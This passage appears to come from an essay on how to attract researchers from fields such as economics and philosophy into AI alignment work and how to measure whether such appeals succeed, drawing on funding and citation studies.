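It is unclear whether interdisciplinary proposals are funded less often because reviewers are biased or because the proposals are worse. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer suspected the reviewers, because a specialist may not know how to judge a plan for combining fields. But a project that combines fields is also harder to do well. *A measure of knowledge flow between specific fields* (2017) describes the evidence as unclear on whether such research has more influence.

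By contrast, a British study found that having a multidisciplinary team was among the features most strongly associated with a proposal's success. *What are the characteristics of an application (or team) which are associated with success or failure* (2011) covers 296 proposals to a health research programme that had already chosen the research questions.

The two results are compatible, because the Australian study measured the range of fields in the project and the British one measured the range of fields in the team. The Australian applicants also had to convince reviewers that their question was worth asking, whereas in the British programme that had been settled in advance. If this explains the difference, a dedicated alignment fund helps newcomers both by adding money and by having reviewers who already accept that the problem matters.

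### What an appeal should expect

If these findings apply to alignment, most recruits will come from nearby fields. The record so far is consistent with this, since Thornley, Bergemann and Morris, and the Stanford physicists all took up alignment with tools from their own fields.

Restating alignment problems in another field's terms therefore matters more than it may seem to. Myers measured distance by the words in a funding call, and Hill and colleagues by the journals in a paper's references. When UK AISI restates an alignment problem as mechanism design, it moves the problem closer to economists on both measures, which costs much less than quadrupling their grants. But a restatement can shorten the distance by leaving out what made the problem unfamiliar, such as the fact that training changes an AI system's goals.

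Money should matter too, but the amounts could be large. Suppose researchers would change fields only for a grant four times the size they could otherwise expect. The Alignment Project's average grant was probably about £450,000, and a researcher who could expect that much elsewhere would need £1.8 million, well above the project's limit of £1 million. But a philosopher who could otherwise expect £20,000 would need only £80,000, so the fund could afford to recruit many philosophers.

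Recruits' first papers will probably also look weak. At the rates Hill and colleagues found, 60 teams that each wrote one paper very far from their earlier work would together produce one high-impact paper, compared with about four if they had stayed close to it. A funder who gave up on a discipline after seeing those papers might be making a mistake, because a recruit's second alignment paper is a shorter move than the first, which now counts as earlier work. If distance causes the penalty, the penalty should shrink as the recruit continues.

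### Why alignment may be different

Most of the scientists in these studies worked in established fields, where newcomers compete with people who have spent decades on the subject. Alignment has few such people. Myers cites two studies by Azoulay and colleagues in which researchers from neighbouring fields moved into a subject after papers on it were retracted or scientists working on it died early. This suggests that established researchers keep some outsiders away, and that a young field may be easier to enter.

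A newcomer to alignment is also less likely to find that somebody solved the problem decades ago. But with few people already in the field, there are fewer to supervise a newcomer, review the work or cite it, and economists worried that their usual journals wouldn't publish it. The COVID-19 result is another reason for caution, because the penalty appeared even though hardly anybody had worked on that disease before 2020.

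Citations may be a particularly poor guide in a field this small. If 300 people work on a subject, a useful paper can reach all of them and still have few citations. A mediocre early paper may collect hundreds if the field then grows quickly, because later authors need something to cite in their introductions.

The estimates may also be out of date. Myers's data on NIH calls end in 2009, when a biologist who wanted to understand a paper in another field had to find a colleague or a textbook. A current AI model can explain the paper and write much of the code for a first experiment. This should make it easier to change fields, although the newcomer still needs a job and a journal to publish in.

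### Finding a comparison group

To measure the effect of an appeal, researchers need to estimate how many people would have moved without it. The simplest way is to compare the discipline with a similar one that received no appeal. Suppose that in the three years after an appeal to economists, the share of economists working on alignment rose from 4 to 12 in 10,000, while the share of political scientists rose from 3 to 8. The estimated effect of the appeal is the difference between the two increases, 8 minus 5, or 3 in 10,000 economists.

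This assumes that the two disciplines would otherwise have changed by the same amount. They may not have, because people write appeals to disciplines that already look promising, and this exaggerates the effect. Events such as the release of ChatGPT also interest some disciplines more than others. If political scientists read the economists' appeal and acted on it, the comparison would understate the effect. It would also be hard to find a discipline that nobody has appealed to, because lists have named dozens.

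Rejected applicants make a better comparison group in some ways. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals from teams that were interested and had a credible plan. If most of those teams were working on alignment three years later without the grant, the money made little difference to whether people moved. But the reviewers presumably funded the stronger proposals, so part of any gap between the groups would reflect ability. Some of the rejected teams may also have found money elsewhere. And the comparison measures only the effect of the grant, not of the call, because both groups had responded to the call.

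A randomized experiment would avoid most of these problems. A professional society could send a list of alignment problems to a random half of its members and count how many in each half took up the subject. But so few people change subjects that the effect would be hard to detect. At the rate in Myers's data, about three of 5,000 members who received nothing would take up alignment. If the appeal doubled that rate, five or six of the other 5,000 would, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Members might also forward the list to each other. Measuring more common outcomes, such as attending a workshop or starting an application, would make the experiment more practical, but those outcomes are weaker evidence of sustained work.

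### Dating the move

The date of each recruit's first alignment paper is mainly useful for ruling out an appeal as the cause. Joshua Gans's paper on an AI that makes paperclips came out in 2017, before Irving and Askell's essay or UK AISI's list for economists, so neither can have prompted it. A paper that came out after an appeal might still have had another cause.

Publication dates also lag behind a researcher's change of field, by an amount that varies between disciplines. A computer scientist may publish within months, while an economist may wait years for a journal's decision. If economists take three years to publish, the papers that appear in the first three years after an appeal come from people who had started before it. An analyst who ignored this lag would credit the appeal with their work and miss the people it recruited.

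Dating a researcher's move into alignment also requires deciding which paper counts as the first. An economist may write about delegation for ten years and then add a paragraph on AI to get a grant. A narrow definition of alignment would exclude useful theory, while a broad one would date the move to before the economist had heard of alignment.

Published papers are also biased because, as Myers points out, they record only successful moves. A psychologist who gives up after a year of debate experiments leaves no paper. Grant applications are better evidence of willingness to move because they include people whose plans failed.

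### Asking the recruits

Recruits can say which argument persuaded them and what nearly stopped them, which dates and counts don't show. For *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers about how their work changed between a grant and the resulting publications. Almost all mentioned chance discoveries, and some described failed experiments, conversations with collaborators, and funders who let them alter their plans. Coburn concluded that a funder who wants to redirect research will probably have to do more than offer money for a particular problem.

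These accounts are also the easiest to distort. People remember a striking essay more easily than months of casual conversation with a colleague, and grantees have a reason to flatter their funder. Recruits may mention the problem's importance and leave out the salary. Interviewers usually talk to people who stayed, so they hear more about what worked than about what drove others away. The 2025 exchange about Wei Dai's list was valuable partly because the philosophers in it explained why they had chosen other questions.

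It would help if employers and funds asked all applicants, when they apply, where they first heard of alignment, what they had already done on it, and what they would do if rejected. Applicants' memories would be fresher, and the answers would include those of people who later failed or left. Some would still say what they thought the employer or fund wanted to hear, so it should promise not to show reviewers the answers.
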